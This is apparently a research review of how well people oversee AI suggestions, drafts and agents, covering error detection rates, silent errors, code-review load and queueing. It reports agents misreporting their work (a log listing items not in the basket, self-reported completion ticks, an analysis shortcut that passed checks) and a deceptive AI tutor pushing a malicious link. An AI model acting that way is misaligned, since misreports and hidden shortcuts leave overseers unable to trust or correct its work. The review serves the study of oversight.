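Dell'Acqua's experiment provides evidence that people check less when an AI is more accurate. But he tested only two imperfect AIs and gave each recruiter only one, so his results can't show whether checking declines suddenly or gradually. Both AIs also had error rates far above the 2% at which the engineer stops checking. The maze studies also can't show whether the decline is sudden, because they compared only two levels of pay, and each person saw only about two wrong suggestions at each level.

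## How well do people catch errors in AI suggestions and drafts?

The recruiters and the maze solvers worked with AIs that only made suggestions. To find out whether people miss more errors as an AI moves from suggesting to drafting to executing, researchers would have to change only that step and keep the task and the errors the same. Of five recent experiments with language models, four test only suggestions and one tests only drafts. Some of them vary how much of its thinking the AI shows, which partly reveals how oversight changes as people receive more help.

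Most of these experiments required participants to answer every item. The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about the detection rate, less about coverage, and none about whether people would have corrected an error in time.

### From evidence to a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. A second AI also judged each sentence after searching the web. It was correct on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where it was least confident. People working alone were more accurate than the AI on those 280, so their judgement was most useful there.

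Ten groups of about 70 people each saw different parts of the second AI's output. On sentences where its verdict was right, seeing only search results and the quotations it had selected as evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where its verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for people working alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

With the AI's reasoning and verdict added, accuracy rose to 86% when the AI was right but fell to about 45% when it was wrong. The 45% figure is an estimate based on the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.

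We can roughly order the groups by how much of the judgement the AI did for them. On sentences the AI got wrong, showing the verdict alone, or the reasoning without the verdict, lowered accuracy by 0.17 to 0.34 on the statistical model's scale. Showing the verdict with a confidence score lowered it by 0.36, and showing evidence, reasoning and verdict together lowered it by 0.64 to 0.77. Only the drops of 0.36 or more were statistically significant, so Jain and colleagues conclude that people rely too much on a verdict when something else accompanies it. But 0.34 and 0.36 are almost the same, and the estimates look more like a gradual decline than a sudden one.

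A second experiment found a larger loss of accuracy from showing people an AI's verdict alone. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort instead of just saying "good job". They judged 20 responses in each condition, chosen so that GPT-4's verdict was wrong on four. Seeing the verdict raised the share of wrong decisions on those four by 14 percentage points among tutors and 22 points among online participants. Adding written reasoning raised it by a further 9 points among tutors and 4 points among online participants.

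This resembles the Berlin life-support experiment, in which accuracy dropped once the machine offered a diagnosis. The two recent experiments may have had different results because they introduced the AI differently. The fact-checkers saw repeated warnings that it could be wrong, whereas GPT-4 was right on the first five responses in each condition, which may have encouraged the tutors to trust it.

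Signal detection theory helps explain why evidence and a verdict have different effects, because it measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones (their sensitivity) separately from how readily they agree. If each disagreement with the AI counts as a flag, the fact-checkers' average scores imply a sensitivity of about 0.85 for people working alone, 1.2 with evidence, and 0.95 with evidence, reasoning and a verdict. Adding the reasoning and verdict undid most of the improvement from evidence and made people more willing to agree with the AI.

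By the same calculation, the tutors' sensitivity when they saw GPT-4's verdict was 0.41, almost identical to the online participants' 0.42. The tutors caught more of GPT-4's errors because they disagreed with it more often, which also led them to reject more of its correct verdicts. These are rough figures based on group averages, with only four errors per person in each condition. If a company replaces casual reviewers with experienced ones, the new reviewers may reject more of the AI's verdicts without being better at telling which are wrong.

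People still missed the AI's errors when they spent more time or could earn a bonus for accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that participants spent 10 to 12 seconds on each response when they saw written reasoning, compared with about 7 seconds without AI, but caught fewer of the AI's errors. Jain and colleagues offered some fact-checkers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. On the sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus helped people working alone, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than people who didn't. In the maze experiments, by contrast, higher pay reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted.

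These results suggest that the engineer with the duplicate customer records might do better if her AI showed her the two sign-up dates and order histories without saying whether to merge them. Neither experiment tested whether it is safe to show the AI's recommendation after the person has decided.

The benefit of evidence may also fade. In a later round with the same pool of fact-checkers, who had more practice by then, people working alone got 74.1% of the difficult sentences right, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output reduced accuracy to 70.0%. A reviewing tool that a company tests only on beginners could therefore make its experienced staff less accurate.

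### Checking against a source

People do better with an AI's verdict when they can quickly check it against a document. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied lawsuits over unpaid debts in Los Angeles. If the other side doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can rule in favour of the party suing, which is called a default judgment. Court staff must first check that the paperwork meets a list of legal requirements, such as proof of when the debtor last made a payment.

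The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases to review. In half the reviews, an AI recommended an answer on each requirement, explained it and linked to the relevant passage in the case file. The AI had in effect completed the whole review, but its answers were still suggestions because the students had to enter every decision themselves.

Students with the AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students without it, spent about a quarter less time on each requirement, and caught most of the AI's mistakes. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the AI had judged correctly, but they gained more accuracy from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones.

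Students with the AI also missed fewer defects in the cases themselves. The published rates imply that they missed 14 of 89 defects, while students without it missed 22. Six of the eight extra defects they found were violations of one requirement, that the creditor must not ask for more money than in the original complaint. For the other requirements, students found about as many defects with the AI as without it.

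Like the fact-checkers who did worst, these students saw a verdict with reasoning and evidence. They probably did better partly because their questions were easier to settle. To check the date of a last payment, for example, a student could click the citation and see whether the date was on the page, where the cited passage was highlighted. Someone checking a claim on the web may have to weigh several sources that disagree. Making errors easy to see also helped in the maze experiments.

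However, Worledge and colleagues did not test recommendations without citations, so the training or the type of case could also explain the result. A link to the two original records would probably help the engineer most if those records contain something decisive, such as different dates of birth.

The students also had up to ten minutes for each case, while the court's attorneys average four. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none, even though six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. A reviewer with four minutes may never open the citations, so staff at a busy court would probably catch a smaller share of the AI's mistakes than the students did.

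### Letting the AI choose what people check

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of helping people answer questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The questions ranged from reading comprehension and graduate-level science to spotting AI assistants that were deceiving their users. The main comparison covers 122 questions, of which GPT-5-mini had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly.

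One group saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On questions the AI had got right, this raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points compared with working alone. On questions the AI had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and people adopted an AI suggestion in 61% of their responses.

Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but there is little sign in their figures that the suggestions made people less accurate. People working alone answered only 19.3% of these questions correctly, so most of those who followed a wrong suggestion would probably have been wrong anyway. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 13. The second suggested answer may even have helped, because 22% of the responses that followed a suggestion were correct even though the AI's main answer was wrong. However, the researchers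 noticed that people seemed to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

For another group, the AI broke each question into about nine smaller ones. It answered those it was confident about, asked people for help with the other 20%, then combined all the answers into one. This made no significant difference overall, whether the AI's original answer was right or wrong, but the results varied greatly by type of question. When the researchers took the most common answer among several people, accuracy rose from 45% to 55% on 20 questions that required looking up a chain of facts, but fell from 50% to 8% on 12 graduate-level science questions.

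The method failed completely on deception. The majority judged 9 of 17 conversations correctly without help, but none correctly with the smaller questions. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to trick a user into clicking a malicious link. GPT-5-mini wrote ten questions about gardening, the topic of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

This is largely a failure of coverage, because the AI selected which points people reviewed and flagged only those where its confidence was low. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the engineer's AI merges a father and son into one person with high confidence, a system that sends her only low-confidence merges will never show her that mistake.

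Small questions may still work well for jobs that divide into independent look-ups, especially if a person has first checked that the questions cover the whole job. The experiment can't show whether people are safer when they answer these questions without seeing the AI's answers, because the paper describes the display as hiding those answers in one place and showing them in another.

### Errors in the plan behind a draft

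An AI may show the user a plan before it drafts a long piece of work. The plan shown to the engineer might include the step "treat records as duplicates if the name and postcode match". If she spots the flaw in that line, she can prevent hundreds of wrong merges without reading all 4,000 pairs.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review such plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Each task came with an AI-written plan and a finished draft based on it. In three of the tasks, the researchers planted an error (a wrong step, a missing step, or unnecessary steps) in the plan, and it carried over into the draft.

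Participants first rated how ready the work was to use. Most then had to answer questions about the plan before giving written feedback:

- The assumptions prompt asked what the AI must have taken for granted in a particular step.
- The what-if prompt asked which step was most critical and what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered both prompts, and a fourth answered neither.

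People who received the assumptions prompt accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who received the what-if prompt accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was the only statistically significant one. The experiment therefore favors the assumptions prompt over the what-if prompt, but it doesn't show that either is better than no prompt.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result less certain. In that analysis, people given the assumptions prompt had lower odds of accurate feedback than people given no prompt. Accuracy was also higher on the tasks with planted errors, although it was lower in the raw results. A coding mistake that swapped right and wrong answers could explain both reversals, but the paper presents them as genuine findings.

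Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce the number of faulty drafts they accepted. A company should therefore test such prompts with planted errors instead of asking its staff which they prefer. It should also expect people to miss more errors at work than in this experiment, where everyone had to write feedback and could earn a bonus for doing it well.

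### Why the miss rates do not form one curve

The table shows how often people gave a wrong answer, or accepted faulty work, when the AI was wrong. If a study also measured people's error rate on the same items without AI, that rate comes first.

| Task | Reviewers | Type of AI error | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts (Jain and colleagues) | About 70 online workers per group | Wrong verdicts on sentences where the AI had low confidence | 38.5% without AI; 36.0% with evidence; about 55% with evidence, reasoning and verdict |
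| Judging praise (Chen and colleagues) | 47 trained tutors | Wrong verdicts on 4 of every 20 responses | 51.6% without AI; 66.0% with verdict; 75.0% with verdict and reasoning |
| Judging praise (Chen and colleagues) | 48 online participants | The same | 53.6% without AI; 75.5% with verdict; 79.7% with verdict and reasoning |
| Answering mixed questions (Xu and colleagues) | Online workers | Wrong answers to questions where the AI had low confidence | 80.7% without AI; 75.4% with two suggested answers; 79.5% with smaller questions |
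| Reviewing court cases (Worledge and colleagues) | Law students | Wrong recommendations that arose naturally | Less than half with cited recommendations |
| Reviewing plans and drafts (Ghosh and colleagues) | 214 online participants | Planted errors in the plan, carried into the draft | Fewest with the assumptions prompt, most with the what-if prompt |

Arranging these rows by how much work the AI did, to look for a sudden rise in missed errors, would implausibly suggest that oversight improves when the AI does more. The law students received a complete set of recommendations and missed less than half of the AI's errors, while people who saw two possible answers missed three-quarters.

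The share of errors people catch varies mainly because the tasks differ in difficulty. Without AI, people were wrong on about 39% of the items in one study and 81% in another. Guessing also catches half of the errors in a yes-or-no judgement but very few when people have to write their own answer.

The AI's error rate also varied, from 62% on the mixed questions to 20% on the judgements about praise and about 7% on the court recommendations. Rarer errors are harder to catch, so the same people might have missed a different share of them with a different mix of items.

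A fairer comparison is with people who judged the same items without AI. On the items GPT-4 got wrong, the tutors who saw its verdict were right 30% less often, and the online participants 47% less often. Adding written reasoning increased these drops to 48% and 56%. The fact-checkers were right about 27% less often when they saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict, but did no worse when they saw only evidence. People who saw two possible answers to the mixed questions also did no worse.

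The losses therefore range from zero to more than half, even though the AI was only making suggestions in all these cases. The size of the loss depended heavily on what the AI displayed and who was reviewing it. We can't make the same comparison for drafts, because no one in the writing experiment did the tasks without AI.

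## How well do people catch errors after an AI agent has done the work?

When an agent carries out a task by itself, the person responsible may see only the finished result and a list of passed tests. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records and comes back an hour later. If the merge crashed, she will find an error message, but if the agent combined a father's record with his son's, everything will look fine. The second mistake is a *silent error*, one that produces no alarm, failed test or other visible sign. In recent experiments, people missed about half of the silent errors in agents' work. Oversight may therefore drop more sharply from visible to silent errors than from one step of delegation to the next.

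### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks. A coding agent wrote each solution straight into the file. Participants could then read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent or correct the code by hand. The code had to pass an automatic check before they could move on, and they were warned that the check covered only basic functionality. The arrangement falls between drafting and execution, because the agent changed the file without asking but the participant decided when to hand the code over.

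In each of two rounds, participants saw one correct solution, one with a planted silent error that passed the check, and one with a planted visible error that failed it. A comment beside the failed check pointed out the problem.

Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The paper doesn't give a rate for visible errors, but it was almost certainly near 100%, because those errors failed a check that participants had to pass before moving on. The gap therefore partly reflects the experiment's rules, which let participants submit code with silent errors but not code that failed the check.

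The visible errors were also cruder. In four of the six tasks, the faulty program returned nothing or an empty list, whereas the silent errors were subtle logic errors. To isolate the effect of the warning, researchers would have to plant the same error with and without a warning from the check.

The silent errors themselves varied enormously in difficulty:

| Task | Silent error | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
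|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
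| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants were about as confident when they failed as when they succeeded, so a manager would learn little by asking reviewers how sure they are. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed or failed to fix the silent error, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

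Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked might work better, as long as she compares each person's answers only with their own other answers. Sixteen participants fixed one silent error and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, though they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the error.

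Skill in Python seemed to help more than experience with AI agents, which made no measurable difference. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

### Looking in the wrong place

Few of the failures came from people who simply accepted the agent's code. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond what the rules required. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got, and the 43 unsuccessful ones ended at these points:

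| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |

In the task about members' charges, for instance, both the supplied example and a test with a cancelled charge gave the right answer despite the error. To find the error by testing, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the total was not zero.

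As in the Berlin life-support experiment, an activity log would be misleading, because participants did extra checking in 92% of the tasks but produced evidence that could reveal the error in only about half. When they recognised an error, they usually fixed it (28 of 32 cases). Most failures to correct errors happened because participants chose unhelpful checks.

Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed a silent error, compared with 43% when they failed to fix one. They may have been reading or thinking, but keyboard activity alone isn't enough to confirm that. Measures of eye movement, heart rate and breathing did not reliably predict who would succeed.

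Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They checked no more often in the second round, but they chose better tests and interpreted the results correctly more often. Between the rounds they had seen how their first three solutions performed, and one participant said the results made them suspect a trap. Two-thirds of the agent's solutions also contained an error, a far higher rate than most reviewers see at work, so in everyday use people may fix even fewer than the 28% fixed in the first round.

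### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews before the experiment, one person recalled finding that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". The experiment provided some evidence that an obvious failure restores attention, and weaker evidence that the effect wears off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between.

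The figure of 1 in 11 (9%) is weak evidence of an abrupt decline, in which one success was enough to wipe out the benefit of the warning. It comes from six people, and its 95% confidence interval extends to about 41%. It is also suspiciously low. Participants fixed 14 of 36 silent errors (39%) when the error came before the visible failure in a round, so they should have returned to about that rate if the extra alertness had merely worn off.

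Chance may explain part of the drop, and so may the choice of tasks, although the difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for difficulty (p = .020). A correct solution straight after a failure may also reassure people more than an ordinary success does. The researchers call the result suggestive. The paper's totals are also slightly inconsistent, because its 40% success rate after a visible failure implies 14 fixes, not 13. The p-value from one test matches 13 of 24 for the first group, so the contrast may be a little larger than the published counts suggest.

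If obvious failures do prompt people to look harder, agents that repair those failures themselves could weaken oversight. A company could plant errors to keep people alert, but it would need to do so often if one correct result is enough to make them less careful again.

### Reading the agent's record of its work

Programmers can test code, but someone who asks an agent to search the web often has only the answer and a record of how the agent reached it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check such work. Each study took place at a large technology company and had 12 participants. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and records its steps as text and screenshots.

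In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once and could change the agent's plan or take over the browser. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, these were the results:

| Job | Attempts that ended wrongly |
|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online shopping basket | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

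In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The one failed pizza order included unwanted side dishes, and the participant believed a log entry that listed three items when the basket held two.

These figures measure the joint result of person and agent, not the share of the agent's errors that people caught. Still, they show that people can end up with a wrong answer even when they have every means of intervening.

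The second study tested whether a shorter summary would help. Participants judged finished answers using one of three displays, with the full record still available. They caught wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

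For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full record, so that clicking an item showed the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
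| Average confidence when they missed one (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24, and that the gain came from two right answers they no longer rejected.

The new display may still be useful when reviewers are short of time. Participants took about 5% less time per answer overall, so they could check slightly more of the agent's work at the same detection rate. But they were also more confident when they missed errors, which is a greater concern because a confident reviewer has less reason to ask a colleague or look again.

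One likely cause is that the display marked requirements as completed with a green tick. The researchers added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent was wrong to report it as met. The engineer would have the same problem if her agent listed "no merges of different people" as completed. She would learn more from a list of merged records with different dates of birth, drawn directly from the database.

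### Watching, steering and auditing

In experiments, researchers tell participants to check an agent's work, but at their own jobs people decide when and how to check it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers about this. The developers put in most of their effort before or after the agent's run. Beforehand they set limits, such as forbidding certain deletions, and worked out a plan with the agent. Afterwards they reviewed the result. They rarely watched while the agent worked, and when they did, they mostly skimmed.

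This arrangement made sense for small tasks. Developers broke large jobs into pieces that the agent could finish quickly, so they had little to gain from watching. Intervening could also be inefficient. One developer had to stop an agent that had gone off course and start again, because it didn't recover when given better instructions.

The developers reviewed results more carefully for some jobs than for others. One approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Many treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, or assumed that an agent had followed a plan because the plan looked good. Relying on passing tests would have missed every silent error in the Python experiment. Some developers trusted the agent more on subjects they knew less about.

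These interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. Agents now do much longer jobs, so an early mistake has more time to spread before anyone reviews the result. The interviews can't show whether developers have responded by watching more closely.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes an error that ordinary checks would miss. A laboratory that tests agents on biological data had one compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined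 how the agent had produced the answer.

The second example concerns software that labels when a fly's leg is on the ground. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs normally, and the graph looks plausible.

The lead researcher checked for larger mistakes by plotting the fly's left and right legs, which alternate when it walks. A check like this takes seconds and doesn't rely on the agent's explanation, but it would miss a one-frame shift because the legs would still appear to alternate. Similarly, the engineer's list of conflicting dates of birth would miss a wrong merge where one date was blank.

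The scientists also disagreed about how much to steer the agent in advance. Detailed instructions leave it less room to choose a bad method. But someone has to write them, and if they spell out the whole method, a successful run is weak evidence of what the agent can do alone. Auditing everything afterwards is also hard. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

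People may do best at checks that draw on knowledge of the subject. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three live experiments by teams of AI agents and a human. The human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors, often by noticing in a graph that a result made no scientific sense. The agents more often found problems through code and logs. The percentages come from a record of who caught each error, so they leave out errors that nobody caught and don't measure how many the human would have found alone.

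### Does visibility matter more than delegation?

If the visibility of errors matters more than the degree of delegation, people should miss silent errors at a similar rate whether the AI suggests, drafts or executes. The available figures are compatible with this. People caught 39% of the silent errors in the Python experiment and 54% of the wrong answers in the third web study, both within the range of roughly 20% to 64% found in experiments where AI only made suggestions. But the tasks differed so much that delegation could have a substantial effect that these comparisons don't reveal. None of the studies of agents included a condition with less delegation, such as participants writing the code themselves with AI suggestions.

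Errors also go unnoticed in conversations with chatbots. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 such conversations and found that users showed no sign of noticing a problem in 79% of those that went wrong. This probably overstates how many failures escaped notice, because in 63% of all the conversations the user wrote only one message and so couldn't react to the reply. In longer conversations, 50% of failures drew no visible reaction, and some of those users may have noticed the problem and left.

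Incident reports also show similar failures at different levels of delegation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 public incidents into 12 types of failure and found every type at both low and high autonomy. This suggests that no wholly new kind of failure appears once an agent acts alone. But they used only two levels of autonomy, and a type found at both could still be far more common at one.

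AI agents have more trouble with silent errors too. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a tool's result as a problem in about 91% of cases when the tool failed openly, but in 59% when it silently returned corrupted data. They also raised a problem in 27% of cases where the tool worked properly. An engineer who relies on her agent to report problems will therefore hear about most crashes but far fewer of the silent errors, which she is also likely to miss.

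The evidence for a single sharp drop between visible and silent errors is weaker. In the Python experiment, participants fixed 75% of the easiest silent errors and 8% of the hardest, a difference of 67 points. The gap between visible errors and the easiest silent ones is at most 25 points, because participants could fix no more than 100% of the visible ones. Errors seem to vary by degree in how much work a person must do to expose them, and those revealed by a failed test take the least.

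Delegation can still lower oversight by changing the mix of errors that reach a person. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, half of them visible and half silent, and an engineer catches all the visible ones and 40% of the silent ones, for a total of 70. Now suppose the agent is allowed to run the tests itself and repairs 45 of the 50 visible errors before she sees the work. She catches 25 of the remaining 55 errors (five visible and 20 silent), so her oversight capacity falls from 70% to 45%. She still catches the same share of each type of error, and the same 30 silent errors get past her.

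This decline would be gradual if agents slowly got better at repairing visible errors. It could be sudden if the company changed one setting to let the agent run tests and try again. In either case, a falling catch rate would be a poor reason to take the tests away from the agent. The company would do better to add tests for currently silent errors.

If oversight declines, people will probably start missing the most harmful errors first. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 kinds of agent failure. Users tended to expect the kinds they judged more serious, such as bypassing a security control, to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These ratings are opinions, and users may find hidden failures more frightening. Records from real systems can't easily show whether serious failures are harder to notice, because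 they contain only the failures that someone eventually discovered, as *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) points out in its study of one agent system.

To test directly whether detection depends mainly on how visible an error is, researchers could plant the same errors in suggestions, drafts and completed actions, and show a failing test to only half the participants. If it does, participants who see the failing test should catch far more errors at all three stages, and those who don't should catch about the same share at each stage.

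Even that result would not make execution as safe as drafting, because a visible sign helps only if it appears before the harm is done. Wang and colleagues found incidents at high autonomy in which nobody could undo the agent's action or the action harmed people who had never used the agent. Oversight capacity could therefore fall sharply when agents move from drafting to executing, even if people still detected errors just as well.

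## What happens to code review as the volume of AI-written code grows?

Participants in experiments check a fixed amount of work, but at a software company, coding agents can write changes faster than people can read them. Most teams use *pull requests*, which are proposals to change a shared body of code that others can review before someone merges them. An agent that opens a pull request is drafting, since its code has no effect until someone merges it. Millions of pull requests are public, so researchers can study how people review them outside the laboratory. These records provide much evidence about coverage but little about the detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the code contained.

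### Is 400 lines too much to review at once?

A well-known rule is that reviewers should read no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. It comes from a study at Cisco Systems in which 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months. The company that sold the reviewing software analysed the 2,500 reviews and published a summary on CM Crossroads, a website for software developers. The rule is based on a chart of defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found per thousand lines. Density fell steeply in reviews of more than 200 lines, and the company concluded that the data show exactly where "too much" begins.

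A density chart can show a cliff like this even if the reviewer finds the same number of defects every time. If she always finds 8, her density is 40 defects per thousand lines in a 200-line review, 20 in a 400-line review and 10 in an 800-line review. The curve drops fast at first and then flattens because the number of defects stays constant while the number of lines grows.

Suppose a reviewer finds 8 defects in each of three changes, which are 200, 400 and 800 lines long. Whether she is doing worse on the longer ones depends on how many defects they contain. If each change has exactly 8, she catches them all. If the code has 50 defects per thousand lines, the lowest rate to expect in new code according to the Cisco summary, the changes contain 10, 20 and 40 defects, and she catches 80%, 40% and 20% of them. That would be a serious loss, but there would be no threshold at 200 lines or anywhere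 else, because her detection rate halves each time the length doubles.

A reviewer who spends the same time on every review could produce this pattern. Cisco's reviewers typically found about 15 defects an hour. At that rate, finding 8 defects takes about 32 minutes, and finding all 40 in the longest review would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes. According to the summary, concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes.

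In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) provide better evidence, though about review speed rather than length. They measured the share of defects that reviews removed from two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower removed more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs. Speed still made a difference after they accounted for the developers' ability. But the developers were reviewing their own programs, and 200 lines an hour was an existing recommendation, not a point where the researchers found a sudden drop. *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005) also found that people who review consistently may still go faster than recommended.

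The time needed to review a pull request varies greatly between AI agents. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied public pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. The median pull request changed 63 lines for OpenAI's Codex and 495 lines for Anthropic's Claude Code. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 19 minutes for the first and about two and a half hours for the second. The number of pull requests alone can therefore be a very poor measure of reviewers' workload.

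The complexity of code affects how well people review it, as does its length. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. They accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labelling the code as written by a person or an AI made no clear difference.

### Queues grow before reviewers run out of time

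The engineer who spends 15 minutes on each change and has 30 hours a week can review 120 changes. She will fall behind well before the volume reaches 120, because changes arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the simplest model from queueing theory, with one reviewer, random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average number of changes waiting or under review is

load / (1 − load)

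where load is the share of her available time that the work requires.

| Load | Changes a week | Average number waiting or under review | Average working time from arrival to finished review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 1 | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 108 | 9 | 2.5 hours |
| 95% | 114 | 19 | 5 hours |

When the number of changes rises from 108 to 114 a week, the delay doubles, although the reviewer still reviews all of them. Above 120 a week, the backlog keeps growing. At 150, it grows by 30 changes a week and reaches 300 after ten weeks, unless she skips some changes, reads faster or turns work away.

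Review delays do no direct harm when the AI only drafts changes, because unreviewed changes stay out of the live system. But if the AI puts changes into use before they are reviewed, a longer queue means the reviewer corrects fewer errors in time.

Delay can also make people hurry. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average. They still examine every application, so the detection rate falls while coverage stays the same.

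Reviewers can protect their time by refusing work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that reviewers are more likely to defer, redirect or reject AI-written pull requests that lack a clear purpose, evidence of testing or a person who takes responsibility. The paper also cites an analysis of 294 projects, whose analysts estimated that one-time contributors' merge rate was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Turning work away keeps the remaining reviews thorough, but projects may lose good contributions from newcomers.

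### A company that tripled its output

The most detailed evidence on volume comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Volume had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

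The table shows the share of pull requests that received each type of review. The last two columns convert these shares into counts, based on a total that grows from 100 pull requests to 310.

| Type of review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
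| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Any AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

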